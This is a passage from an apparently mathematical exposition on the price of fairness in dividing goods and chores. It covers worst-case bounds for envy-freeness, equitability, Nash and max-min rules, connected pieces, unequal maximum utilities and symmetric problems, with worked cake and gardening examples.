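The right-hand form separates the two conditions for a loss. Bob must value the chocolate enough to get less than half of his total value without it (*b* above 1/2), but less than Ann does (*b* below 1). The derivative is zero where $b^2 + 2b - 2 = 0$, so the price peaks at *b* = √3 − 1, about 0.732, where it is 8 − 4√3, or about 1.072.

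No other two-agent problem has a higher price of fairness, however many goods it has. Caragiannis and colleagues proved this directly for proportionality, which is the same as envy-freeness with two agents. Call the agents Ann and Bob, and suppose the optimum is unfair because Bob values his share at less than 1/2. The best fair allocation gives him just enough of Ann's goods to raise that value to exactly 1/2, so he also values what Ann keeps at 1/2. Let *a* be Ann's value for what she keeps and *c* her value for what she gives up.

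The planner moves the goods that Bob values most highly relative to Ann. For the goods that move, the ratio of his value to hers is therefore at least as high as for the goods she keeps, where it is (1/2)/*a*. So Bob gains at least *c*/(2*a*), and the total falls by at most *c*(1 − 1/(2*a*)). Ann's utilities add up to 1, so *c* is at most 1 − *a*. Since the fair total is *a* + 1/2,

$$\text{price} \ \le\ 1 + \frac{(1-a)\left(1 - \frac{1}{2a}\right)}{a + \frac12}$$

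This is largest at *a* = (1 + √3)/4, where it equals 8 − 4√3. Reaching that value requires *c* = 1 − *a*, so the vanilla Bob has from the start must be worth nothing to Ann. The worst case therefore pairs Ann, who values only one part, with Bob, who values both.

### Equitability

The best equitable allocation gives each agent φ, the highest utility that all the agents can have at once, so its total utility is exactly *n*φ. The proof of the max-min bound compared the optimum with *n*φ, because the max-min allocation's total is at least *n*φ. The price of equitability is therefore also at most $(n+1)^2/(4n)$.

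Caragiannis and colleagues had proved that the worst-case price of equitability lies between this number and *n*, and that it is exactly 9/8 for two agents. The max-min argument shows that their lower bound is tight for every *n*.

When *n* is odd, the worst case again consists of specialists and generalists, but in different proportions. If every agent has utility φ, the *k* specialists receive *k*φ units of goods and the *n* − *k* generalists receive *k*(*n* − *k*)φ. There are *k* units, so φ = 1/(*n* − *k* + 1) and the price is *k*(*n* − *k* + 1)/*n*. This is largest when slightly more than half the agents are specialists, whereas the price of envy-freeness is largest with about √*n* specialists. When *n* is even, the example of Caragiannis and colleagues has *n*/2 specialists and *n* goods, so half of the goods have no specialist.

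The price of fairness can differ greatly between the rules. With fifty specialists and fifty generalists, it is 1.96 for envy-freeness and 25.5 for equitability. Envy-freeness guarantees each generalist only a hundredth of its total value, and giving all fifty that much takes half of the goods. Equitability requires generalists and specialists to have equal utility. A generalist needs fifty units of goods for each unit of utility, so everyone ends up with a utility of only 1/51.

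Ann and Bob's cake shows the same contrast on a small scale. To make their utilities equal, Ann gives Bob a fraction *b*/(1 + *b*) of the chocolate, which leaves each with utility 1/(1 + *b*). The price of equitability is therefore (2 − *b*)(1 + *b*)/2.

| Bob's value for the chocolate, *b* | Price of envy-freeness | Price of equitability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.094 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.125 |
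| 0.6 | 1.050 | 1.120 |
| 0.732 | 1.072 | 1.098 |
| 0.9 | 1.042 | 1.045 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The price of equitability is highest at *b* = 1/2, where envy-freeness does not reduce total utility. The allocation with the highest total utility gives Ann everything she values and Bob half of what he values, and Bob does not envy her. Equitability still requires taking a third of the chocolate from Ann.

### When each agent must get one connected piece

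All these bounds apply when the planner can cut the goods into as many pieces as necessary. Aumann and Dombb calculated the worst-case prices when the cake is a line and each agent must get a single interval. This restriction lowers both the optimal total and the fair total in the ratio.

The result hardly changes for envy-freeness and proportionality, where the worst-case price is at most about √*n*/2 + 1. When *n* is a square number, the example with specialists and generalists still has a price above √*n*/2. In it, √*n* specialists each want a different stretch of the cake, and the generalists value the whole cake evenly. For 100 agents, the worst-case price lies between 5.26 and 6.00.

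The proof of the upper bound relies on counting cuts. An envy-free division among *n* agents has *n* − 1 cuts. Suppose another division gives some agent an interval that contains α of those cuts, so that it overlaps α + 1 of the envy-free pieces. The agent values each of those pieces at most as much as its own envy-free piece, so its utility is at most α + 1 times its utility in the envy-free division. Each cut can fall inside only one of the new intervals, so the *n* − 1 cuts limit how much all the agents together can gain.

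In the worst case, about √*n* agents share the cuts evenly. With a hundred agents, ten get 9.9 cuts each and their utilities rise from 1/10.9 to 1, while the other ninety stay at 1/100. Total utility rises from about 1.82 to 10.9, a factor of 6.00. Cuts come in whole numbers, so no real division matches this exactly, but ignoring that can only raise the bound.

The argument holds for every envy-free division, including the worst, so the bound also limits the strong price. With unlimited cuts, the strong price can be as high as *n*. Connected pieces prevent so large a loss because a planner with only *n* − 1 cuts cannot give everyone a little of everything.

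Aumann and Dombb show that with connected pieces, the worst-case price of equitability lies between *n* − 1 + 1/*n* and *n*, roughly four times as high as with unlimited cuts when there are many agents. In their example, *n* − 1 agents each want only a thin sliver of the cake, the slivers lie at regular intervals of 1/*n*, and the last agent values the whole cake evenly. Any interval much longer than 1/*n* contains an entire sliver, so giving it to the last agent would leave another agent with nothing. In an equitable division, the last agent therefore gets barely more than 1/*n*, and so does everyone else. Without the equitability requirement, each sliver can go to the agent who wants it, and the last agent still gets about 1/*n*. With unlimited cuts, the last agent could collect all the cake between the slivers, and everyone would have nearly 1.

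### Dividing chores

A chore is something that agents would rather not have, such as a cleaning job or a stretch of road to maintain. Each agent has a disutility for each part of the work, scaled so that all the work together has a disutility of 1. The utilitarian optimum is the allocation with the smallest total disutility. An allocation is proportional if nobody's disutility exceeds 1/*n*, and envy-free if nobody would prefer another agent's work to their own. Caragiannis and colleagues define the price of fairness for chores as the smallest total disutility of any fair allocation divided by that of the optimum. This inverts the ratio used for goods, so that the price is still 1 when a fair allocation is optimal and greater than 1 otherwise.

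In *Dividing Connected Chores Fairly*, Heydrich and van Stee worked out the prices of fairness when each agent must take a single connected piece of the chore. The table compares the results for chores and goods with more than two agents.

| Rule | Goods, any cuts | Goods, connected | Chores, any cuts | Chores, connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | about √*n*/2 | √*n*/2 to √*n*/2 + 1 | (*n* + 1)²/4*n* to *n* | *n*/2 to *n* |
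| Envy-free | about √*n*/2 | √*n*/2 to √*n*/2 + 1 | at least (*n* + 1)²/4*n* | no limit |
| Equitable | (*n* + 1)²/4*n* | *n* − 1 + 1/*n* to *n* | *n* | *n* |

For proportional division of connected chores, Heydrich and van Stee note that Hoffmann and colleagues independently proved the exact figure to be *n*.

The price of proportionality can be far higher with chores than with goods, because one agent who minds the work less than the others can be enough to cause a large loss. Suppose three people share two jobs. Two of them have a disutility of 1 for the first job and 0 for the second, and the third has 1/2 for each. Total disutility is lowest, at 1/2, when the third person does the first job and the others do the second. But proportionality limits each person's disutility to 1/3, so the third person can do only two thirds of the first job. The others must do the rest, at a disutility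 of 1/3, which makes the fair total 2/3 and the price 4/3. The same construction with *n* people gives a price of $(n+1)^2/(4n)$, and the fair allocation is also envy-free if the others split their work evenly. For two people, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the worst-case price is exactly 9/8 for both proportionality and envy-freeness.

Equitability can raise total disutility by a factor of up to *n*. If one person hardly minds a job that everyone else hates, the optimum gives that person the whole job and total disutility is tiny. An equitable division makes each of the *n* people bear nearly that much. The factor cannot exceed *n*, because the planner can split each part of the work so that everyone suffers equally from it, and nobody then suffers more than the person who minds that part least would from doing all of it.

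A proportional division of chores has a total disutility of at most 1. If the optimum is not proportional, someone's disutility exceeds 1/*n*, so the price of proportionality is below *n*. This argument fails for envy-freeness because an optimum with total disutility close to zero can still leave one person doing a little work and envying another who does none. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore give no finite upper bound on the price of envy-freeness for three or more people.

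When each person must take one connected stretch, even two people can face a price close to 2. Suppose two gardeners share the work on a long flower bed. One minds only a small weedy spot in the middle, and the other minds every metre equally. The total burden is smallest, just over 1/2, when the second gardener takes the spot and everything to one side of it. But that gives the second gardener slightly more than a fair share. The only proportional division cuts the bed exactly in half, through the spot, and gives each gardener a burden of 1/2, for a total of 1.

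With three people, Heydrich and van Stee find that the price of envy-freeness has no upper limit. Suppose three gardeners must weed four patches in a row, and each has 10,000 points of dislike to spread over them:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gil | 100 | 9,799 | 100 | 1 |
| Hana | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Ivo | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 4,000 |

The optimum has Hana weed the first three patches and Gil the fourth, for a total of 1. Ivo does nothing, so Gil envies him. To end the envy, Ivo must take on work that Gil dislikes at least as much as Gil's own. The connected division that does this with the smallest total gives Ivo the last hundredth of patch 3, which Gil rates at 1 and Ivo at 30. The total is then 31, so the price is 31. Replacing Gil's two 100s with smaller numbers, and his 1 with a much smaller number, raises the price without limit.

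Ivo would not mind weeding patch 2, which Gil hates, but he cannot reach it because Hana's stretch surrounds it. If she gave up one end, somebody else would have to weed patch 1 or patch 3. If pieces did not have to be connected, Ivo could take a tiny strip from the middle of patch 2, and the price would be 1.

The price of 31 also makes the loss look larger than it is. Fairness adds 30 points of dislike, which is 0.3% of what any one gardener would suffer from weeding the whole bed. With goods, a fair total is never below 1 on the scaled measure, so a high price always means a large loss of utility. With chores, the optimum can be close to zero, so a price is hard to interpret without the optimal and fair totals.

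## Bounds when some agents can gain far more than others

The worst-case bounds so far assume that all agents have the same maximum achievable utility. We can rescale utilities to meet this assumption when they only express preferences but, as Cao and colleagues also stress, not when they measure a real quantity such as life years, minutes of flight delay or money.

The equal-maximum bounds can be far too low when some agents can gain much more than others. Suppose Alice values the chocolate at $90 and the vanilla at $10, while George values them at $6 and $4, so their maxima are $100 and $10. The Nash allocation then loses 20% of the highest possible total, and the max-min allocation loses 34%. The equal-maximum bounds for two agents are 6.7% and 11.1%.

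### The theorem for unequal maxima

Bertsimas and colleagues proved a second theorem for this situation. Let $L_i$ be agent *i*'s maximum achievable utility, $L_{\max}$ and $L_{\min}$ the largest and smallest of these maxima, and $\bar L$ their average. If the utility set is convex and compact and every maximum is above zero, then

$$\text{loss}_{\text{Nash}} \le 1 - \frac{2\sqrt n - 1}{n}\cdot\frac{L_{\min}}{L_{\max}} - \left(\frac1n - \frac{L_{\min}}{\sum_i L_i}\right)$$

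$$\text{loss}_{\text{max-min}} \le 1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}\cdot\frac{\bar L}{L_{\max}}$$

When all the maxima are equal, the max-min rule is sure to keep at least a share $4n/(n+1)^2$ of the optimum. The max-min formula multiplies this share by the average maximum divided by the largest. The Nash formula multiplies its own equal-maximum share, $(2\sqrt n-1)/n$, by the smallest maximum divided by the largest. The term in brackets adds to the share kept, by an amount that is zero when all the maxima are equal and approaches 1/*n* when the smallest is negligible. With equal maxima, both formulas reduce to the original bounds.

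### Scaling and scaling back

The proof divides each agent's utility by its maximum, so the equal-maximum theorem applies to the scaled problem. Both rules are scale-invariant, so they choose the same allocation in the original and scaled problems. The proof then converts the totals back to the original units.

Let *T* be the highest total in the original units and *S* the highest total in scaled units. One scaled unit is worth at most $L_{\max}$ original units, so *T* is at most $L_{\max} S$. No agent can exceed its maximum $L_i$, so *T* is also at most $\sum L_i$.

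The max-min allocation gives every agent at least a fraction φ of its maximum, where φ is the highest fraction that all the agents can have at once. Its total is therefore at least $n\varphi \bar L$. Dividing by $L_{\max}S$ gives

$$\frac{\text{max-min total}}{T} \ \ge\ \frac{\bar L}{L_{\max}}\cdot\frac{n\varphi}{S} \ \ge\ \frac{\bar L}{L_{\max}}\cdot\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}$$

where the last step comes from the equal-maximum proof.

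The Nash allocation gives agent *i* a fraction $1/n + q_i$ of its maximum, where $q_i$ is never negative. Counting each extra fraction as if it went to the agent with the least to gain,

$$\text{Nash total} \ \ge\ \bar L + L_{\min}\sum_i q_i \ =\ (\bar L - L_{\min}) + L_{\min}\Big(1 + \sum_i q_i\Big)$$

The last bracket is the Nash total in scaled units, which is at least $(2\sqrt n - 1)/n$ times $S$. Dividing the first part by $\sum L_i$ and the second by $L_{\max}S$ gives the two terms of the Nash formula.

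The max-min formula is exact for some patterns of maxima. One example is Bertsimas and colleagues' communication network, where three short flows each use one link and two long flows use all three. Suppose each unit of data yields a utility of 10 on a short flow and 1 on a long one. The optimum gives each short flow a rate of 1, for a total utility of 30. The max-min rule gives every flow a rate of 1/3, for a total of 10.67. The loss is 64.4%, exactly the formula's value, compared with 44.4% when all flows have the same utility per unit.

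Bertsimas and colleagues could not determine whether their Nash formula is exact when the maxima are unequal, and Cao and colleagues later showed that it is not. The proof loses precision because it values every extra fraction at $L_{\min}$ and uses two upper bounds on *T* that a single problem need not reach together.

### A limit on the Nash loss without convexity

Nicosia and colleagues found a simpler limit that holds for any maximum utilities and does not require a convex utility set, provided a proportionally fair allocation exists. In a convex problem, this is the Nash allocation. In other problems it may not exist, but when it does, it still maximises the product of utilities.

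Its utilities $u_i$ are positive and satisfy the inequality from the equal-maximum proof:

$$\sum_i \frac{v_i}{u_i} \le n \quad \text{for all possible utilities } v$$

None of the terms is negative, so none can exceed *n*, and $v_i \le n u_i$ for every agent. If $v$ is the utilitarian optimum, summing these inequalities shows that the highest total is at most *n* times the fair total. The loss is therefore at most (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 50% for two agents and 90% for ten.

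Their example comes arbitrarily close to this limit. Several agents want to pack items into a container of size 1, and each agent's utility is the total size of its packed items. In a case with four agents, the first has one item of size 1 and another of size 0.25, and the others each have one item of size 0.01. The planner can pack the large item, for a total utility of 1, or the four small ones, for a total of 0.28. The second choice is proportionally fair because switching to the first would multiply one agent's utility by four and reduce the others' to zero, so the ratios of new to old utility add up to 4, the number of agents. The loss is 72%, and it approaches 75% as the other agents' items shrink.

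The limit holds only if a proportionally fair allocation exists. In another of their examples, one agent has items of size 1 and 0.01, and a second agent has only an item of size 0.02. The planner must choose between utilities of (1, 0) and (0.01, 0.02), neither of which is proportionally fair. The max-min rule picks the second pair and loses 97% of the total, and the loss approaches 100% as the small items shrink.

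The same inequality gives a tighter limit when the planner knows the highest total. As in the equal-maximum proof, it guarantees each agent at least 1/*n* of its maximum. The fair total is then at least $\bar L$, so

$$\text{loss} \ \le\ 1 - \frac{\bar L}{T}$$

For convex problems, this bound also holds for the max-min rule, which gives the same guarantee. When the value of Alice and George's cake is measured in dollars, the average maximum is $55 and the highest total is $100, so the loss under either rule is at most 45%.

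### The exact bounds

Cao and colleagues found the exact worst case for every list of the agents' maximum utilities. They kept utilities in their original units and searched directly for the utility set that makes the fair total smallest relative to the optimal total.

Order the agents so that $L_1 \ge L_2 \ge \dots \ge L_n$. For each *k* from 1 to *n* − 1, calculate

$$\text{loss}_k = 1 - \frac{\left(\sqrt{L_1} + \dots + \sqrt{L_k}\right)^2 + L_{k+1} + \dots + L_n}{n\,(L_1 + \dots + L_k)}$$

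If $L_2 \sum L_i \le L_1^2$, the exact Nash bound is the largest of these numbers. Otherwise, it is the larger of that number and

$$1 - \frac{\left(\sqrt{L_2^2 + 2L_1L_2 + (L_1+L_2)R} + \sqrt{L_1L_2}\right)^2}{n\,(L_1+L_2)^2}, \qquad R = L_3 + \dots + L_n$$

which covers problems where the second agent gets only part of its maximum in the optimum.

As with equal maxima, the worst case for the first formula involves specialists and generalists. The *k* agents with the most to gain are the specialists, and each wants a different one of *k* goods. The remaining agents are the generalists, who want all the goods and value each in proportion to the square root of its value to its specialist.

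The exact max-min bound also depends on how many agents are at the top of the list. Write $S_k = L_1 + \dots + L_k$, and look for the largest *k* that satisfies $(n-k-1)L_{k+1} < S_k \le (n-k+1)L_{k+1}$. If there is one, the bound is

$$1 - \frac{4L_{k+1}\sum_i L_i}{\left(S_k + (n-k+1)L_{k+1}\right)^2}$$

If there is none, take the smallest *k* for which $S_k > (n-k+1)L_{k+1}$. The bound is then $1 - \sum L_i / \big((n-k+1)S_k\big)$.

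### Two agents

For two agents, the bounds depend only on the ratio of their maximum utilities. The table compares the largest possible losses under the 2011 formulas with the exact values.

| Larger maximum ÷ smaller | Nash, 2011 | Nash, exact | Max-min, 2011 | Max-min, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 1.5 | 29.1% | 16.8% | 25.9% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 37.6% | 25% | 33.3% | 25% |
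| 5 | 48.4% | 40% | 46.7% | 40% |
| 10 | 49.9% | 45% | 51.1% | 45% |
| 100 | 50.1% | 49.5% | 55.1% | 49.5% |

With maxima of 10 and 1, the 2011 Nash formula works out as

$$1 - 0.914 \times \frac{1}{10} - \left(\frac12 - \frac{1}{11}\right) = 0.499$$

The exact formula has only *k* = 1 to consider, which gives 1 − (10 + 1)/(2 × 10) = 0.45.

The price of fairness can reach 45% even with a single good. Suppose one kidney would give the first patient ten more years of life and the second patient one. If the planner may use a lottery, both rules give each patient a 50% chance, for an expected total of 5.5 years instead of the 10 from giving the kidney to the first patient.

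In the last row, the 2011 Nash formula gives a bound slightly above 50%, but the argument by Nicosia and colleagues limits the loss to 50%. It is therefore worth calculating more than one bound.

Unequal maxima can also change which of the two rules loses more. Nicosia and colleagues prove that with two agents, a proportionally fair allocation never has a lower total utility than the allocation that maximises the smallest unscaled utility. When the maxima are equal, the latter is the max-min allocation, so the Nash rule never loses more than the max-min rule. But if Alice's values are $0.90 and $0.10, while George's are still $6 and $4, the Nash rule loses 42.5% and the max-min rule 34%, whereas the Nash rule lost less when Alice had the larger maximum.

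### Many agents

In the calculations by Cao and colleagues, the bounds rise as the agents' maximum utilities become more unequal. For nine agents with equal maxima, the exact Nash bound is 44.4%. It rises towards 88.9% as one agent's maximum grows relative to the others', whereas the 2011 Nash formula peaks at 89.7%, when that maximum is about 23 times each of the others'. For *n* agents, the supremum is 1 − 1/*n*, which the exact bound approaches when one agent can gain a great deal and the rest almost nothing.

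For large *n*, Cao and colleagues describe the exact worst case as 1 − O(1/*n*) for both rules, so the share of the optimum that each rule keeps shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The 2011 formulas allow larger losses, of 1 − O(1/*n*^1.25) for the Nash rule and 1 − O(1/*n*²) for the max-min rule. The next table gives the smallest share of the optimum that each result guarantees for any maxima.

| Agents | Exact, both rules | Nash, 2011 | Max-min, 2011 |
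|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.68% | 0.039% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.044% | 0.0004% |

As a ratio, the exact worst-case price is *n*. *Approximability Landscape of Welfare Maximization within Fair Allocations* (2022) proves that the worst-case price of EF1 for indivisible goods is also exactly *n* when utilities are unscaled.

The two Nash bounds differ most when a few agents have much less to gain than everyone else. Suppose eight agents have a maximum utility of 1 and a ninth has 0.1. The exact bound is 48%, but the 2011 formula gives 85% because it depends on the smallest maximum. Raising the ninth agent's maximum to 0.2 lowers the 2011 bound to 80% but barely changes the exact one. Cao and colleagues point out that this makes the exact bound more reliable when the small maxima are hard to estimate.

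They also drew the maximum utilities of 100 agents at random from a bell curve centered at 1 and cut off at zero. The two bounds agree at 81% when all the maxima are equal, and the 2011 bound rises faster as their spread increases.

### Checking the maxima before quoting a bound

A planner whose utilities are in years, minutes or money should list each agent's maximum before using a bound that assumes equal maxima, because even a small difference matters. For two agents, the exact Nash bound is 8.7% when their maxima differ by 10%, compared with 6.7% when they are equal.

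The single-good example gives a quick way to test a bound for any number of agents. If all the agents want the same good, both rules split it equally, so the fair total is the average maximum, $\bar L$, and the optimum is the largest maximum, $L_{\max}$. The loss is $1 - \bar L/L_{\max}$. Such a problem exists for any set of maxima, so no valid worst-case bound for those maxima can be lower than this loss. For ten agents, one with a maximum of 5 and the rest with 1, the loss is 72%. The equal-maximum bounds for ten agents are 46.7% and 66.9%, both below 72%, so neither applies here.

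When the test gives a number close to 1 − 1/*n*, the worst-case bound provides little information beyond the number of agents. If the planner can find the highest total, $1 - \bar L/T$ may give a much lower bound. If the same ten agents each want a different good, the highest total is 14 and the average maximum is 1.4, so the formula gives a bound of 90%, although the actual loss is zero. If they all want the same good, the formula gives 72%, which is the actual loss. The formula is therefore most useful when the agents compete for the same goods. In other cases, the planner has to compute the fair total.

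## When agents' utilities are symmetric

When one agent can gain far more than the others, the worst-case price of fairness approaches the number of agents. Other problems have a price of exactly 1, meaning that a fair division doesn't reduce total utility. This is true when two people want different parts of a cake, and also when they have exactly the same tastes. Both examples follow from a general result that the price is 1 if a problem is symmetric and its utility set is convex.

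### Three meanings of "symmetric"

Writers on fair division apply the idea of symmetry to three different conditions, and only two of them make fairness free.

*Envy-free Allocations with Individual Payments* (2026) uses "symmetric" to mean that agents have identical utility functions, so they all value any given bundle equally. It gives identical shifts and identical machines as examples.

This section uses "symmetric problem" in a broader sense. A problem is symmetric if swapping the agents, with a matching swap of goods where needed, leaves it unchanged. Suppose Alice values the chocolate at 9 and the vanilla at 1, while George values the chocolate at 1 and the vanilla at 9. Their tastes are opposite, but swapping both the people and the flavours gives the same problem.

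Finally, all agents may have the same maximum achievable utility. Cao and colleagues explain that if the utilities only express preferences, a planner can always rescale them to make these maxima equal. Equal maxima then don't indicate how similar the agents' tastes are.

| Condition | Alice's values | George's values | Price of envy-freeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical utilities | 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 | 1 |
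| Symmetric problem | 9 and 1 | 1 and 9 | 1 |
| Equal maxima only | 9 and 1 | 6 and 4 | 1.04 |

If agents have identical utilities and any bundle can go to any agent, the problem is symmetric. In a symmetric problem, all agents have the same maximum utility. Neither converse holds, and equal maximum utilities alone allow large losses. In the worst case for 100 agents, which has ten specialists and ninety generalists, every agent has a maximum utility of 1, but the Nash allocation loses 81% of the highest possible total utility.

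### Why fairness costs nothing

Take two agents and a utilitarian optimum that gives them $v_1$ and $v_2$, with a total of *y*. Because the problem is symmetric, the utilities $(v_2, v_1)$ are also possible, and their total is also *y*. Because the utility set is convex, it contains the midpoint of the two:

$$\tfrac12 (v_1, v_2) + \tfrac12 (v_2, v_1) = \left(\tfrac y2, \tfrac y2\right)$$

So there is an allocation that has the highest possible total and gives both agents the same utility.

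The argument for *n* agents is the same with more exchanges. We take every exchange that leaves the problem unchanged, apply it to the optimum, and average the results. If these exchanges can move every agent to every other agent's position, each agent occupies each position equally often in the average. Every agent therefore gets *y*/*n*, the average of the optimal utilities, and the total is still *y*.

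This allocation is also the one that each of the main fairness rules selects:

- The product of *n* numbers whose sum is at most *y* is largest when each of them is *y*/*n*, so this is the Nash allocation.
- The lowest utility can never exceed the average, which is at most *y*/*n*. Only this combination of utilities reaches that limit, so it is the max-min allocation. Scaling does not change this, because the agents' maxima are equal.
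- All agents have the same utility, so the allocation is equitable, and no equitable allocation has a higher total.

The same holds for the α-fairness family at every α above 0, since each of these rules ranks equal utilities above any other combination with the same or a lower total. The price of fairness is therefore 1 and the loss is 0% under all these rules, for any number of agents.

With two agents, the result holds for any bargaining rule that satisfies symmetry and Pareto optimality. The symmetry axiom is a condition on the rule, not on the problem, and requires that swapping the agents' names swap their utilities. If the utility set is symmetric, the swap leaves it unchanged, so the rule must give both agents the same utility. Pareto optimality then requires the highest equal utilities available, which are (*y*/2, *y*/2) when the set is also convex. Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's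 rule differ on the last two axioms, but they choose the same point in a symmetric convex problem.

### A rotation is enough

Nicosia and colleagues call a problem symmetric only if every reordering of a feasible list of utilities is also feasible. The averaging argument works under a weaker condition, that the allowed reorderings can move any agent to any other agent's position, as rotations can.

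Suppose three people divide a cake with three parts:

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Lou | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Mia | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The table stays the same if everyone moves down one row and every part moves along one column, with the last going back to the start, but not if only Kim and Lou swap places. If Mia gets nothing, Lou can have 9.5 while Kim has 3, but Kim can have at most 9 while Lou has 3. The problem therefore fails the stricter definition, but fairness still doesn't lower the total utility. When each person gets their favourite part, all three have a utility of 6, and the total of 18 is the highest possible.

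When utilities are additive, a quick first check for symmetry is whether every agent has the same values in some order. If not, no exchange of agents and goods can reproduce the table. If so, the problem may still not be symmetric. Suppose Lou's values change to 6, 3 and 1, the same as Kim's, and Mia's change to 3, 6 and 1. The lists match, but two people now prefer part 1 and only one prefers part 2, so no exchange can put Mia in Kim's position.

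The highest total in this second problem is 13, with part 2 going to Mia and the other parts to Kim and Lou. If Kim and Lou share their parts equally, they get 3.5 each, Mia gets 6, and nobody envies anyone, so the price of envy-freeness is still 1. Max-min fairness requires moving a third of part 2 from Mia to Kim and Lou, so that everyone gets 4. This lowers the total to 12, so the price of max-min fairness is 1.08.

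### An optimum without envy

An agent may envy another even when their utilities are equal, because it may value the other's bundle above its own. With divisible goods, however, a symmetric problem also has an envy-free optimum.

For additive utilities, this follows because the Nash allocation is envy-free. The following proof covers a wider class of utilities. Suppose there is one unit of each good, and each agent's utility $f_i$ depends only on its own bundle, is continuous, never falls as the bundle grows, and has constant or diminishing returns. An exchange that carries agent *i* to agent *j* also rearranges the goods by some σ, and *j* values the bundle $\sigma x$ as *i* values $x$, so $f_j(\sigma x) = f_i(x)$.

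**A symmetric optimum.** With constant or diminishing returns, applying every exchange to a utilitarian optimum and averaging the resulting bundles, this time instead of the utilities, gives another utilitarian optimum, because an agent's utility from an average bundle is at least the average of its utilities. Let $x_i$ be agent *i*'s new bundle. No exchange alters this allocation, so whenever an exchange carries *i* to *j*, agent *j*'s bundle is agent *i*'s with the goods rearranged, $x_j = \sigma x_i$. All agents therefore have the same utility.

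**Supply prices.** Maximising the total subject to the supply of each good is a convex programme, so its solution comes with a price $p_g$ for each good. At these prices, each agent's own bundle is its best buy, because it maximises the agent's utility minus the cost:

$$f_i(x_i) - p \cdot x_i \ \ge\ f_i(z) - p \cdot z \quad \text{for every bundle } z$$

where $p \cdot z$ is the cost of bundle *z*. These are not the market prices from the proof that the Nash allocation is envy-free. Here the agents have no budgets, and they buy more of a good until a further unit is worth no more than its price.

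Rearranging a valid list of prices by one of the exchanges gives another valid list, and the average of valid lists is also valid. The planner can therefore average the rearranged lists over all the exchanges, which gives the same price to any two goods that an exchange swaps. Agent *j*'s bundle is a rearranged version of agent *i*'s, so the two bundles cost the same.

If *z* is agent *j*'s bundle, the two costs in the inequality cancel, leaving $f_i(x_i) \ge f_i(x_j)$. So agent *i* does not envy agent *j*.

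Symmetry between the goods matters here. Without it, the general guarantee of Garg and colleagues for diminishing returns limits envy but does not remove it. A symmetric utility set is not enough to remove the envy. Suppose Lena and Theo share one unit of a single good. Lena's utility is the amount she gets, and Theo's utility from *z* units is $\sqrt{2z - z^2}$. The possible utilities then form the quarter disc $u_L^2 + u_T^2 \le 1$, which does not change when the two utilities are swapped.

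The allocation with the highest total utility gives Lena and Theo 0.71 each. Lena needs 71% of the good to reach that utility and Theo needs only 29%, so Theo envies her, because he would get 0.96 from her share. An envy-free allocation must give them equal amounts, so its total is at most 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37, compared with 1.41 at the optimum. The price of envy-freeness is therefore about 1.035. The Nash and max-min prices are both 1, because those two rules depend only on the utility set.

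### Three worked examples

When Alice values the two flavours at 9 and 1 and George values them at 1 and 9, the optimum gives each person their favourite flavour and a utility of 9. The supply price of a flavour is the most that anybody would pay for it, which is 9 for both flavours, so each bundle costs 9 and the total is 18.

Giving everyone the same bundle can be inefficient even when utilities are symmetric. If Alice and George each took half of both flavours, neither would envy the other, but each would have a utility of only 5. Their total of 10 would be 44% below the maximum. The price of fairness is 1, but the strong price is 1.8.

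When agents have identical additive utilities, every division that hands out the whole cake has the same total utility. If Alice and George both value the chocolate at 6 and the vanilla at 4, moving a piece from one to the other lowers one's utility by as much as it raises the other's, so the total is always 10. The price of fairness is therefore 1 under any rule that hands out the whole cake, and so is the strong price.

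Most of these optima are unfair, however. For example, giving Alice the whole cake is a utilitarian optimum, but George envies her. An allocation is envy-free only if they have exactly 5 each. In general, if two agents have the same utility function and neither envies the other, their bundles are worth the same, because each must be worth at least as much as the other. *Envy-free Allocations with Individual Payments* proves this in a setting where agents receive or make payments, and uses it to speed up the search for envy-free allocations.

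Symmetric problems can have unfair utilitarian optima even if the agents' tastes differ. For example, Alice might value the chocolate, vanilla and strawberry parts of a cake at 3, 1 and 6, while George values them at 1, 3 and 6. If Alice gets the chocolate and George the vanilla, the total utility is 12 however they divide the strawberry. George envies Alice if she gets more than two thirds of it, and she envies him if she gets less than one third. An algorithm that returns only one utilitarian optimum may therefore return one that causes envy, although others are fair.

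With diminishing returns, equal utilities can be the only ones that maximize the total. In the square-root example of Bertsimas and colleagues, the two players have identical utility functions and the utility set is $u_1^2 + u_2^2 \le 2$. The highest total is 2, and only the utilities (1, 1) reach it, whether each player takes all of one resource or they split both equally. If one player instead got three times as much as the other, the utilities would be 1.22 and 0.71 and the total would fall by 3.4%. If one player got everything, the total would be only 1.41.

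### Between the symmetric cases

The two-part cake that gave the worst case for two agents also shows what happens between the two kinds of symmetry. Ann wants only the chocolate, while Bob values the chocolate at *b* and the vanilla at 1 − *b*. Their tastes are mirrored at *b* = 0, when Bob wants only the vanilla, and identical at *b* = 1, when he wants only the chocolate. Both value the whole cake at 1 for every *b*, so their maximum utilities are equal.

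The price of envy-freeness is 1 at both ends, 1.05 at *b* = 0.6 and 1.04 at *b* = 0.9. These two values of *b* lie on either side of the two-agent peak that Caragiannis and colleagues found.

The price stays at exactly 1 until *b* exceeds 1/2, so a small change has no effect when tastes are almost mirrored, but even a small difference matters when they are almost identical. At *b* = 1, every division of the chocolate is optimal, including an equal one. At *b* = 0.98, Ann values the chocolate slightly more than Bob does, so the only optimum gives her all of it and leaves him with a utility of 0.02. Fairness requires giving him nearly half of the chocolate.

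The loss is still small, because each unit that moves lowers the total by only 0.02. The price at *b* = 0.98 is 1.01, and it rises by about half a percentage point for each further percentage point that Bob shifts from chocolate to vanilla. A planner who assumes similar agents are identical will therefore estimate the price almost correctly but get the optimal allocation badly wrong.

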